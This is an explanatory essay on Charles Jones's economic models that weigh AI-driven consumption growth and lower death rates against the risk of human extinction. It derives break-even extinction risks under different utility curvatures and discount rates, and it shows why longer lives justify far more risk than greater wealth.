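# Why longer lives outweigh greater wealth in models of AI growth and extinction risk

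## What do growth-versus-extinction models weigh against each other?

Growth-versus-extinction models are economic models of whether a society should use advanced artificial intelligence if it could make everyone much better off but could also kill everyone. An economist writes down what people value, works out how much AI would add to it, and solves for the largest chance of human extinction that the gain would justify. The economist does not need to know how dangerous AI is to calculate this limit.

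In the best-known model, from *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) considers an AI that raises the growth of consumption per person from 2% a year to 10%. After fifty years, people would consume about 150 times as much as today, compared with less than three times as much at 2% growth. Under a common assumption about how people value money (γ = 2, explained below), that growth justifies an extinction risk of no more than 4.9%. If the AI also halves the rate at which people die of ordinary causes, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the justified risk rises about sixfold, to 29.0%.

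Both figures are values of the break-even extinction risk, δ*, which is the one-time probability of extinction at which a planner is indifferent between using AI and going without it.

### The planner and the scale of welfare

The planner is a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses whatever gives the highest total expected welfare. "Expected" means that the planner multiplies the welfare in each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Extinction contributes nothing to the sum. So if W₀ is total welfare without AI, and W₁ is total welfare with AI when humanity survives, the planner uses AI as long as (1 − δ)W₁ is larger than W₀, where δ is the chance of extinction. The break-even risk follows directly:

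δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁

Jones's 4.9% implies that 10% growth raises total welfare by only about 5%, and the 29.0% implies that growth and longer lives together raise it by about 41%. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a summary for non-economists, TomHoulden (2024) warns that "it is optimal to" is shorthand for what a planner with a particular discount rate would do.

Total welfare starts from flow utility, the welfare a person gets from one year of life at a given level of consumption, with the utility of being dead set at zero. Sherwin Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, showed that this zero is only a convention. Whatever utility death is given, subtracting it from both the utility of living and the utility of being dead sets death at zero without changing the ranking of any gambles between life and death. How far above zero the utility of a year of life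 is does matter, because that is what a person loses by dying.

For flow utility Jones uses a formula that is standard in macroeconomics, called constant relative risk aversion or CRRA, and adds a constant ū ("u-bar") to it:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), when γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + log c, when γ = 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of what the average American consumes today, and γ (gamma) is the curvature, which measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of the next dollar to a half when γ is 1, a quarter when γ is 2 and an eighth when γ is 3. Economists also call γ relative risk aversion, because someone for whom extra dollars lose value quickly will not risk much to gain them.

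When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each equal percentage rise in consumption adds the same welfare, and the total has no limit. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded. The second term of the formula is negative and shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so utility rises toward ū but never passes it. The constant ū is needed because, without it, utility in this case would be negative at every level of consumption, and the planner would prefer everyone dead.

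### What a year of life is worth

Jones sets the constant ū using what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. Economists scale these payments up to get the value of a statistical life, which is not the amount someone would accept in exchange for certain death. For example, if it costs $2,000 to lower one person's chance of death by one in a thousand, then a thousand people must spend $2 million between them to save, on average, one life (Hall and Jones 2007, *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*). According to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, US policymakers use a figure of around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person.

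For the AI model Jones spreads $10 million over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which comes to $250,000 a year. Average consumption per person is about $40,000. Dividing the one by the other gives 6.25, and he rounds it to 6. This is the value of a life-year, v: what a year of life is worth, measured in years of the person's own consumption. In symbols,

v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. It may seem odd that a year could be worth six times what a person spends in it. But the first few thousand dollars, which buy food and shelter, do far more good than the last few thousand, and a price tag based on the last dollar misses most of that.

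The reciprocal of v is the percentage gain in the utility of being alive from a 1% gain in consumption. If v is 6, 1% more consumption makes a year of life only one-sixth of 1% better. Rosen had already identified this ratio as a key determinant of what people will pay for safety.

The 6 is a round number drawn from a literature whose estimates vary widely. Rosen used the extra wages that men earned in risky jobs to value the life of a 42-year-old at $630,000 in 1986 dollars. With an 8% interest rate, that made a year of life worth 2.8 times earnings, and he noted that some other wage studies gave values up to five times his. Hall and Jones reported estimates from about $2 million to $9 million. Jones's division by 40 also counts a year at age 79 the same as a year at 41. If he had discounted the later years, as he does elsewhere in the model, the same $10 million would have been divided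 among fewer effective years, and each would have been worth more.

Fixing v also fixes ū, which is 6 under log utility, 7 when γ is 2, and 6.5 when γ is 3. When γ is 2, a year at today's average consumption has a utility of 6, a year at twice that consumption has 6.5, and a year at ten times that consumption has 6.9. In these models, a singularity is the limiting case where AI makes consumption infinite at once, which gives a year a utility of 7.

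### Death rates, discounting and two kinds of extinction risk

The death rate, m, is the yearly probability that a person dies of ordinary causes. Jones keeps it the same at every age, so life expectancy is 1/m, or 100 years at a rate of 1% and 200 years at 0.5%. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) does the same calculation with the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, and gets roughly 1,400 years. Real death rates climb steeply with age, so Jones's halving of the rate, which he calls a large change, does not correspond to any particular medicine.

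The planner also gives less weight to later welfare. The discount rate ρ (rho) sets how much less, and small differences in it have large effects over long periods. Toby Ord, another philosopher, points out that at 1% a year, damages that start in 500 years and last a billion years count for less than a single year of the same damages today.

The planner's discount rate also depends on births, which add people who will enjoy future consumption, and deaths, which remove them. With births at rate b and deaths at rate m, the effective rate is ρ − b + m. Rosen found that mortality likewise makes an individual more impatient, because the person may not be alive to see the future. In Jones's baseline, ρ − b and m are each 1%, so the effective rate is 2%. At that rate, an endless run of equally good years counts as much as 50 such years without discounting.

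Extinction risk in these models can be annual or one-time, and it is easy to compare figures for the two by mistake. In Jones's first, simpler model, the planner chooses how long to run the AI, and each year of use carries a chance of extinction. At 1% a year, the chance that humanity is gone is about 10% after 10 years and about 33% after 40. In his second model, the source of the 4.9% and the 29.0%, humanity faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI. A one-time risk of 4.9% is therefore about the same as the total risk from five years at 1% a year.

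For the simpler model, Jones assumed annual risks of 1% and 2%, values he calls "completely made up". In the second model, he solves for the risk instead of assuming it. A reader who believes the true one-time risk is 20% can conclude that, under these assumptions, the planner would reject an AI that brought only wealth but accept one that also halved the death rate. Jones cautions that none of his results are predictive or prescriptive (Gilson, 2024, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*).

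### A bet on one life

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery, in which the patient may die on the table but gains many more years if all goes well. This kind of gamble with a single life illustrates most of the mechanism in growth-versus-extinction models.

Suppose a 40-year-old expects 40 more years at today's average consumption. With γ = 2 and no discounting, the value of that life is the number of years times the utility of each, as in the basic model of Hall and Jones, or 40 × 6 = 240. Now suppose a gamble carries some chance of immediate death but otherwise doubles the person's consumption for life. Surviving the gamble is worth 40 × 6.5 = 260, so the person should accept only if the chance of death is below 1 − 240/260, or about 8%. The limit rises to 13% if consumption would increase tenfold, and to only 14% if it would become unlimited, because a year's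 utility cannot exceed 7.

If the person instead gets ten extra years at the same pay, the life is worth 50 × 6 = 300, which justifies a 20% risk. Forty extra years justify a 50% risk. Just under seven extra years are worth as much to this person as unlimited money.

The table repeats the bet under log utility.

| Prize if the person survives | Highest acceptable risk of death, γ = 2 | The same under log utility |
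|---|---|---|
| Double pay | 8% | 10% |
| Ten times the pay | 13% | 28% |
| Unlimited pay | 14% | any risk short of certain death |
| Ten extra years | 20% | 20% |
| Forty extra years | 50% | 50% |

The curvature of utility affects the value of the money but not the two rows about time. An extra year adds the full 6 at any curvature, because the person continues to live at today's standard.

The figures are lower for Jones's society than for this gambler, for two reasons. The society's economy grows 2% a year even without AI, so extra wealth adds less. The society also discounts the future, so extra years count for less.

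### From safer jobs to artificial intelligence

The parts of this calculation predate concern about AI. In 1988, Rosen asked how to value safety, such as protection from a substance that causes cancer decades after exposure. He answered that removing a risk at some age is worth the expected surplus from being alive from that age on, with later years discounted.

Hall and Jones used the same idea to explain why the share of resources Americans devoted to health rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy at birth rose from 68.2 years to 76.9. They argued that getting richer is reason enough for a society to spend a larger share on health, whereas a common explanation was expensive new technology. Someone who already has two cars gains little from a third but a good deal from another year of life, so the best share to spend on health keeps rising. In their projections, it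 typically passes 30% by the middle of this century. Their result depends on the constant ū. Many earlier papers had left out this constant and could only handle γ below 1. Hall and Jones noted that health spending would stop rising if it were technically impossible to live beyond, say, 100.

Jones (2016), *Life and Growth*, considers technologies that take lives as well as those that save them. An early draft, Jones (2010), also titled *Life and Growth*, describes a "Russian roulette" theory of growth, in which nearly every new idea raises consumption but a very few could kill on a massive scale. In the draft's simplest model, a society should eventually stop pursuing new ideas if γ is 1 or more, because the value of life rises faster than consumption until further growth is no longer worth any added danger. In a richer version, growth slows but does not end. In one example, it falls from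 4% a year to 1%.

*The AI Dilemma* applies this reasoning to a technology that could either kill everyone or let everyone live longer. It came out as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in November 2023, and the final version, Jones (2024), appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in December 2024. Jones rebuilt the second model in between. According to the revision history on his website, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, the April 2024 version adds up whole lifetimes explicitly and lets the planner discount the future at a different rate from private individuals. The figures of 4.9% and 29.0% therefore belong to the 2023 version. The rebuilt model seems to show the same pattern, since Jones told Gilson in May 2024 that halving mortality moves the acceptable risk "from 4% to 25% or even more".

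## Why does extra wealth justify so little extinction risk?

In the first of Jones's two models, the planner chooses the size of the bet by deciding how many years, T, to run the AI, whereas the gambler with one life could only take the bet or refuse it. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at rate g and humanity faces an annual extinction risk of δ. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT).

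Jones compresses the timing to keep the algebra short. The planner picks T, humanity faces the whole risk straight away, and the survivors then consume c₀e^(gT) every year for ever. Without the AI, consumption does not grow at all. Expected welfare for a population of N people is

EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where 1/ρ is the present value of one unit of welfare a year, for ever, at the discount rate ρ.

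N/ρ multiplies everything else, so it doesn't affect the best choice of T. A summary of Jones's May 2023 lecture for Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, lists this among the model's main properties. A larger population puts more lives at stake but also lets more people enjoy the growth, and these effects cancel. Making the planner more patient also leaves the best T unchanged.

### When to switch the AI off

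Suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner is considering one more year. The extra year brings a probability δ of losing everything, which costs δ × u(c) in expected welfare. It also raises consumption by g percent, and that is worth g × c × u′(c). The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and stop when they are equal:

δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Setting the derivative of EU with respect to T to zero gives the same condition. Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves the value of a life-year, v, on the left:

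v(c) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. It stays fixed however long the AI runs, but v(c) rises as people get richer whenever γ is 1 or more. A year of life becomes more pleasant and so a greater loss, while another 1% of consumption adds less and less. Eventually v(c) reaches g/δ, and the planner switches the AI off.

Jones sets g at 10% a year, five times the growth rate of the United States over the past 150 years. In a standard model where growth comes from researchers having ideas, reaching 10% would require the number of researchers to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. He says he chose such a high figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. With an annual extinction risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. The value of a life-year is 6 today, so the planner runs the AI until that value reaches 10.

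Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, with today's consumption set at 1. For v to reach 10, log c must reach 4, so consumption must grow to e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. With a 1% annual risk of extinction, the probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the planner takes a 33% risk of extinction.

When γ is 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 11/7, or 1.57. Growth of 57% takes only 4.5 years and exposes humanity to a total risk of 4%. When γ is 3, v(c) = 6.5c² − 0.5, and the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%.

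| Curvature | Consumption when the AI stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Total extinction risk | Rise in expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 54.6 | 40 | 33% | 12% |
| γ = 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% | 1.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% | 0.7% |

The last column, which is not in Jones's table, multiplies survivors' flow utility by the probability of survival, for comparison with today's flow utility of 6. The log planner accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone for a 12% improvement in expected welfare. Survivors' flow utility rises much more, from 6 to 10, but the risk of extinction reduces the expected gain.

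For comparison with a 55-fold rise in consumption, American GDP per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870, and Jones puts modern American living standards at around 50 times those of the least developed countries. Even so, he told Gilson that the log planner's willingness to gamble surprised him.

The 33% is the risk that the log planner chooses to run when free to stop at any time, while the break-even risk, δ*, is the most the planner would accept for a given gain in consumption. If the 55-fold increase came as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the same planner would accept any risk up to 1 − 6/10, or 40%. For γ = 2, the equivalent offer is 57% more consumption, which has a break-even risk of 5.7%.

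### Why a 2% annual risk stops everyone

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never turns the AI on. The ratio g/δ falls to 5, and the value of a life-year is already 6, which is past the stopping point. In the first year of AI, the expected loss of life would be equivalent to losing 2% × 6, or 12%, of consumption, while growth would add only 10%.

This holds for all three values of γ, including the log case, where a one-in-three risk was acceptable above. Jones calibrates v to equal 6 today at every γ, so planners with different values of γ make the same trade-off today. Their choices diverge only as people become richer, because v then rises slowly under log utility and quickly when γ is 2 or 3. With 10% growth, none of them will start once the annual risk reaches 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

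Jones concludes that decisions under log utility are very sensitive to the size of the risk, and he adds that the range of uncertainty about AI surely includes both 1% and 2%. The stopping rule also implies, though he does not say so, that a log planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer, because the planner runs it for so much longer. The accumulated risk δT at the stopping point is 1 − 6δ/g, which rises as the annual risk δ falls. At an annual risk of 0.5%, the planner runs the AI for 140 years and accepts a total risk of 50%. As the annual risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%.

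With γ = 2, total risk rises only slightly as the annual risk falls, from 4.4% at an annual risk of 1% to a peak of about 5.4% at 0.6%. It then declines, reaching 2.6% at an annual risk of 0.1%. Faster growth does not raise the peak, because total risk depends only on the ratio of g to δ. In Houlden's example, an AI delivers 30% growth at a 1% annual risk, and a planner should run it until a year of life is worth 30 times annual consumption. With γ = 2, this takes five years and the total risk is 4.8%. With log utility, it takes 80 years, by which time people consume 26 billion times as much as today and the total risk has reached 55%.

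The first model has a serious weakness as a guide to the value of wealth. It assumes that nothing grows without AI, so the planner must accept some extinction risk to get any progress. Houlden let 2% growth continue after the AI is turned off, and spread the extinction risk over the years of use. In a nearly logarithmic case with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the planner then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37, for a total risk of about 14%. The one-in-three result therefore depends largely on the assumption that the economy stagnates without AI.

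### Taking the whole risk at once

Jones's second model removes that assumption. The planner either adopts the AI permanently, facing the one-time extinction risk at the outset, or never uses it and keeps the usual 2% growth. With AI, consumption grows at 10% or jumps straight to a singularity. The death rate stays at 1% a year in every case, so the AI's only benefit is greater wealth.

Total welfare is now a sum over a future in which people keep getting richer. With γ = 2 and growth at rate g, flow utility t years from now is 7 − e^(−gt). It starts at 6 and creeps up toward 7. To add up these years, the planner shrinks each one at the effective discount rate, which is 2% in Jones's baseline; call it r. The weighted average of flow utility over the whole future is then

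7 − r/(r + g)

Without AI, the average is 7 − 0.02/0.04, or 6.5. With 10% growth, it is 7 − 0.02/0.12, or 6.83. The break-even risk is δ* = 1 − W₀/W₁, which gives 1 − 6.5/6.83, or 4.9%. In a singularity every year is worth 7, and the break-even risk is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%.

The same calculation for Jones's three values of γ gives the following.

| Curvature | Average flow utility at 2% growth | At 10% growth | In a singularity | Break-even risk, 10% growth | Break-even risk, singularity |
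|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 6.99 | 10.76 | 106 | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 6.50 | 6.83 | 7 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

Jones uses γ = 1.01 to approximate log utility, because his formula for total welfare requires γ above 1. With exact log utility, the averages are 7 without AI and 11 with 10% growth, so the break-even risk is 36%. This is close to the first model's 33%, but largely by coincidence, since the two figures measure different things.

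At γ = 2, most of the welfare gain from faster growth comes from the early increases in the growth rate. Raising growth from 2% to 4% would justify an extinction risk of 2.5%, about half of what 10% growth justifies, and raising it to 30% would justify only 6.3%. Jones told Gilson that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity". That is an exaggeration, but at γ = 2 the 10% economy does bring about two-thirds of the welfare gain that infinite consumption would bring. The remark is badly wrong for the nearly logarithmic planner, because the singularity raises the break-even risk from 35% to 93%.

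### Why infinite wealth buys so little

The 7.1% seems too low at first. Infinite consumption sounds infinitely valuable, and a planner who maximizes expected welfare should accept almost any risk of extinction for something infinitely valuable.

With γ = 2, however, flow utility can never exceed 7, and an American with average consumption today already has a flow utility of 6, so even infinite consumption would add only 1. If the choice were between today's consumption for ever and infinite consumption for ever with some risk of extinction, the break-even risk would be 1/7, or 14.3%, because a 6/7 chance of 7 has the same expected value as a certain 6.

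Ordinary growth would supply part of that missing seventh without AI. At 2% growth, consumption doubles about every 35 years, and when γ is 2 each doubling halves the distance to the ceiling. Americans' flow utility would therefore reach 6.5 in 35 years and 6.75 in 70. Averaged over the future at the planner's 2% discount rate, ordinary growth closes half the gap. The singularity adds only the other half, which reduces the 14.3% to 7.1%.

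Jones's formula for the singularity case, equation (8) in his paper, is the product of these two effects:

δ* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

Here v is the value of a life-year at today's consumption, and g₀ is the growth rate without AI. The first factor is the share of the ceiling that people have not yet reached, which is 1/7 when v = 6 and γ = 2. The second is the share of the remaining gap that ordinary growth would not close, on average, over the discounted future, which is 1/2 when g₀ and r are both 2%.

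A higher γ shrinks both factors. At γ = 3, the first is 1/13, because the ceiling falls from 7 to 6.5, which is closer to 6. The second is 1/3, because each doubling of consumption cuts the remaining gap to a quarter instead of a half. The product is 1/39, or 2.6%.

In the formula, the 7.1% is sensitive to the value of a life-year and the discount rate. If a life-year were worth 3 years of consumption, the break-even risk at γ = 2 would be 12.5%, and if it were worth 12, the risk would be 3.8%. A higher discount rate raises the break-even risk because the singularity delivers its benefits immediately while ordinary growth takes decades, so a more impatient planner puts less weight on the growth that would have come anyway. At an effective discount rate of 4% instead of 2%, the break-even risk is 9.5%.

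### How much the ceiling matters

Jones describes the contrast as one between bounded and unbounded utility. He finds it "unappealing" that a singularity would justify any risk short of certain extinction when γ is 1 or less, and notes that this reaction fits a large economic literature that focuses on γ above 1.

But a ceiling on utility makes the planner cautious only when it is close to the utility people already have. At γ = 1.01, the planner would still accept a 93% risk of extinction for a singularity. The ceiling is 106, and today's average American, at 6, has reached less than 6% of it. Reaching even half the ceiling would take about 4 × 10²⁷ times today's consumption. With 10% growth, where consumption stays finite, the planner would accept almost the same risk with bounded utility at γ = 1.01 (35%) as with unbounded log utility (36%).

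No one has measured how close present utility is to its maximum. The six-sevenths figure comes from assuming that v = 6 and γ = 2. The value of v is based on what people with roughly present incomes will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. The utility formula then extends that evidence to incomes of any size, including infinite ones. Data on safety spending cannot show whether someone with a million times today's consumption would find life one-sixth better or several times better, and most of the result depends on that, whatever the true value of γ.

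Houlden relays an objection to the ceiling from the economist Philip Trammell. People in the future will be able to buy things that do not exist yet, including new medicines, foods and electronics, so a person with unlimited money today may be worse off than a person with unlimited money in a thousand years. A model could represent this by letting ū rise over time. Suppose that AI, and only AI, raised the ceiling from 7 to 8. At γ = 2, the break-even risk for a singularity would go from 7.1% to 1 − 6.5/8, or about 19%. A rising ceiling also makes wealth harder to separate from other benefits, since some of the new goods would presumably be medicines that lengthen life, and Jones models longer life separately.

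### The poor have more to gain

These figures are all for the average American. The value of a life-year rises with consumption, so people with different incomes would accept different levels of extinction risk even if they all had the same γ.

At γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average has a flow utility of 5 and a life-year value of 2.5. In the first model, a 2% annual risk would be equivalent to this person losing 5% of consumption a year. That is less than the 10% gain, so this person would want the AI to run, while the average American would not. In the second model, if everyone's consumption would otherwise grow at 2%, the break-even risk for a singularity is 14.3% for someone who consumes half the average and 3.6% for someone who consumes twice the average. Jones expects people in the poorest countries, and poorer people within the United States, to be more willing to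 accept the risk.

Jones does not extend the comparison very far down the income scale, where the formula can give implausible results. At a quarter of the American average, the formula with γ = 2 makes a year of life worth less than a year's consumption. Jones cites Rosen's argument against such low values, which is that a person would surely give up all their consumption to stay alive, because the dead consume nothing.

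Differences in γ matter as well as differences in income. Jones suggested to Gilson that the entrepreneurs designing AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to take such gambles. An entrepreneur with a γ near 1 and a member of the public with a γ of 2 could agree about how dangerous the technology is and how fast the economy would grow, but disagree about whether a 20% risk was worth it.

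Waiting would also lower the break-even risk for a singularity. At γ = 2, it would fall from 7.1% to 3.6% over 35 years of ordinary growth, because average consumption would double in that time.

### What changed before publication

The tables above reproduce results from the November 2023 working paper. The first model's results seem to have been stable. A draft Jones presented in September 2023 has the same figures for that model, and the slides he used in August 2025 still give a 33% risk for log utility.

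The second model's figure for γ = 2 is probably lower in the published table than in the working paper. The 2025 slides, which summarize the article Jones published in 2024, put the acceptable risk at "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3. That fits the working paper's 1.9% for γ = 3, but not its 4.9% for γ = 2. It also doesn't fit the first model, in which the planner accepts a 4% risk at γ = 2.

The rebuilt model that Jones issued in April 2024 would have this effect. It adds up whole lifetimes, so ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in two ways, because people become richer as they age and later generations start out richer. In the singularity case, this multiplies the break-even risk by a third factor, s/(s + g₀), where s is the rate at which the planner discounts later generations, after allowing for any growth in the number of births. If s is 2%, the 7.1% for γ = 2 falls to 3.6%. If s is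 1%, it falls to 2.4%, and the corresponding figure for 10% growth is 2.2%. These values of s are illustrative, but they show that the rebuilt model can produce a figure close to the one in the slides without changing how people value money.

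## Why do lower death rates justify so much more?

In the calculations above, people who survive the arrival of AI are richer but die at the same rate as before. Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. He expects faster growth and longer lives to come together, because an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year could probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease. Researchers already use AI in drug discovery.

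The choice is otherwise the same as in the one-time-risk model, and Jones's break-even risks are as follows.

| Curvature | 10% growth, death rate still 1% | 10% growth, death rate 0.5% | Singularity, death rate still 1% | Singularity, death rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones calls the effect of the lower death rate "even more dramatic" at γ = 3 than at γ = 2, since the break-even risk rises about fourteenfold instead of sixfold. The ratio is larger mostly because the risk starts from a smaller number. In percentage points, the lower death rate raises the break-even risk by nearly the same amount everywhere in the table, between 23 and 25 points. Once people live longer, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption adds little more than one point at γ = 2 and less than half a point at γ = 3.

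### Where growth and death enter the formula

Jones writes total welfare as a function of the growth rate g and the death rate m. His equation (4), slightly rearranged, is

U(g, m) = N₀ū / (ρ − b + m) − N₀c₀^(1−γ) / [(γ − 1)(ρ − b + m + (γ − 1)g)]

N₀ is the number of people alive today and c₀ is what each of them consumes. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had the highest possible flow utility, ū, from today onward. Dividing by the effective discount rate, ρ − b + m, adds up that utility over all future years. The second term subtracts the welfare lost because consumption is finite, which keeps flow utility below ū.

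The growth rate appears only in the shortfall. Faster growth makes the shortfall fade sooner and infinite consumption removes it, but neither affects the first term. The death rate is in both denominators, so lowering it makes the first term larger.

The break-even risk, equation (5) in the paper, compares welfare without AI (subscript 0) to welfare with it:

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) / U(g_AI, m_AI)

The number of people alive today multiplies both welfare totals and cancels, as it did in the simpler model.

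The death rate is part of the discount rate because deaths leave fewer people to enjoy later years. At a death rate of 1% a year, 37% of the people alive today would still be alive in a hundred years, compared with 61% at 0.5%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper about incentives to prevent extinction, draws on the economist Olivier Blanchard's 1985 "perpetual youth" model, in which the chance of dying does not depend on age. In that model, mortality alone is enough to make people discount the future exponentially.

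### The case of γ = 2

When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7 and today's consumption is 1. Per person alive today, the formula reduces to

U = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the effective discount rate. In Jones's baseline ρ − b is 1%, so r is 2% at the present death rate and 1.5% at half of it. Without AI, growth is 2% and welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 350 − 25 = 325. The other cases follow in the same way.

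| | Welfare at the ceiling | Shortfall | Total welfare | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350 | 25 | 325 | – |
| 10% growth alone | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Singularity alone | 350 | 0 | 350 | 7.1% |
| Lower death rate alone | 466.7 | 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| Lower death rate and 10% growth | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458.0 | 29.0% |
| Lower death rate and singularity | 466.7 | 0 | 466.7 | 30.4% |

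The 25.8% comes from putting a death rate of 0.5% and ordinary 2% growth into Jones's formula. Jones does not report this case, in which only the death rate falls.

Greater wealth can add at most 25, the shortfall without AI, and 10% growth adds 16.7 of that. The lower death rate adds 113.1 with no change in growth. To reach the same total of 438.1 through wealth alone, people with ordinary lifespans would need an average flow utility of about 8.8, which no amount of consumption can provide because the ceiling is 7.

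The two benefits together add 133, slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because people spend their extra years in a richer economy. Each benefit's share of the 29.0% depends on which is counted first. If growth is counted first, it accounts for 4.9 points and the lower death rate for 24.2. If the lower death rate is counted first, it accounts for 25.8 points and growth for 3.2. Either way, longer lives account for more than four-fifths of the total.

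### A ratio of two discount rates

The result is easiest to see if consumption never changes. Each year then has the same flow utility, u(c), and total welfare per person is u(c)/r. The break-even risk for a lower death rate is

δ* = 1 − [u(c)/r₀] / [u(c)/r_AI] = 1 − r_AI/r₀

where r₀ and r_AI are the effective discount rates without and with AI. Flow utility cancels, and consumption with it. With Jones's numbers the break-even risk is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%. Another way to write it is (m₀ − m_AI)/(ρ − b + m₀), the fall in the death rate as a share of the original effective discount rate.

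This holds for any utility function, whatever its curvature, as long as life is better than death. The value of a life-year makes no difference either, because doubling it would double both the planner's loss from extinction and the gain from longer lives.

In Jones's model consumption does grow, but a very high curvature leads to the same 25%. As γ rises, the ceiling falls toward 6, the flow utility that Americans already have at today's average consumption. The shortfall shrinks toward zero, with or without AI. Total welfare then approaches 6/r₀ without AI and 6/r_AI with it, so

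δ* → 1 − (ρ − b + m_AI) / (ρ − b + m₀) = 1 − 1.5/2 = 25%

The acceptable extinction risk converges quickly as γ rises. For 10% growth and a halved death rate, Jones's figure is 26.5% at γ = 3, and the formula gives 25.1% at γ = 10.

The 25.8% figure for a lower death rate alone at γ = 2 is slightly above the limit because a planner with a lower effective discount rate gives more weight to later years, when ordinary growth has made people richer. This raises weighted average flow utility from 6.50 to 6.57.

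For a singularity, the wealth and longevity effects multiply exactly. Longer lives lower the chance of survival that the planner requires from 100% to 75%, and infinite consumption lowers that 75% by a further 7.1%, to 69.6% (0.75 × 0.929). The break-even risk is therefore 30.4%. Wealth alone would justify a risk of 7.1%, but it adds only 5.4 percentage points to the 25 that longer lives justify.

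The value of a life-year therefore matters much less when AI also halves the death rate than when it only raises wealth. At γ = 2, the break-even risk for a singularity alone is 12.5% if a life-year is worth 3 years of consumption and 3.8% if it is worth 12, a threefold difference. If the death rate also halves, the break-even risks are 34.4% and 27.9%. Income also matters less. A person who consumes half the American average would accept a 35.7% risk for a singularity and a halved death rate, and one who consumes twice the average would accept 27.7%.

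The 25% does depend on the discount rate. Houlden notes that the US government has endorsed a rate of 2% and the British government uses 3.5% for the first 30 years of a project. If the population would be stable without AI, births and deaths cancel and the planner's effective rate is ρ. The American figure then matches Jones's baseline. With the British figure, the ratio is 3/3.5, and the halved death rate justifies a risk of 14.3% instead of 25%. Infinite consumption on its own would justify 9.1% at that rate, so the gap between longevity and wealth is much narrower. The two justify about the same risk at an effective rate of 5%. Above that, a planner with γ = 2 would accept more risk for infinite consumption than for a halved death rate.

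### The benefits of longer life arrive late

The gambler in the earlier example accepted a 50% risk of death for a life twice as long. Jones's planner accepts about half that risk because of discounting. Without discounting, halving the death rate would raise a person's expected remaining life from 100 years to 200. With ρ − b at 1%, the 100 years count as 50 and the 200 count as 66.7, so the second hundred years are worth a third as much as the first.

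A lower death rate saves only one person in 200 in the first year, and the difference builds slowly as the survivors accumulate. Faster growth raises welfare much sooner. The table below shows the welfare that each benefit adds over time when γ = 2, discounted to the present.

| Welfare added within | 10% growth alone | Lower death rate alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 40 years | 11.7 | 16.2 |
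| 100 years | 16.2 | 56.7 |
| All time | 16.7 | 113.1 |

For about the first 27 years, growth is more valuable than the lower death rate. After 40 years, growth has delivered 70% of its total value, while the lower death rate has delivered 14%. Half of the value of the lower death rate comes after the first century. The planner who accepts a 29% chance of immediate extinction therefore does so mostly for benefits in the distant future, which depend on the death rate staying at 0.5% throughout. Jones makes the optimistic assumption that the death rate falls immediately and never rises again.

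### What "in the same units" means

Jones's own explanation is that reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as extinction risk, whereas consumption first has to pass through a bounded utility function. He makes the point with the simpler model, where the AI carries an annual extinction risk of δ. A person's chance of surviving T years is then

S(T) = e^(−(δ + m)T)

The model treats extinction risk and the ordinary death rate alike, so only their sum matters. Suppose an AI brings an extinction risk of 0.5% a year and cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Each person's yearly chance of dying is still 1%, and the chance of living another 40 years is still 67%, so any growth in consumption is a net gain. In slides from August 2025, Jones writes, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." The model gives no extra weight to everyone dying together, and whether it should is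 a separate moral question.

Houlden works out what the same idea does to the decision about when to switch the AI off. He supposes that the number of people grows at rate n while the AI runs, for example because of better medicine, and stops growing afterwards. The planner's condition changes from v(c) = g/δ to

v(c) = g/(δ − n)

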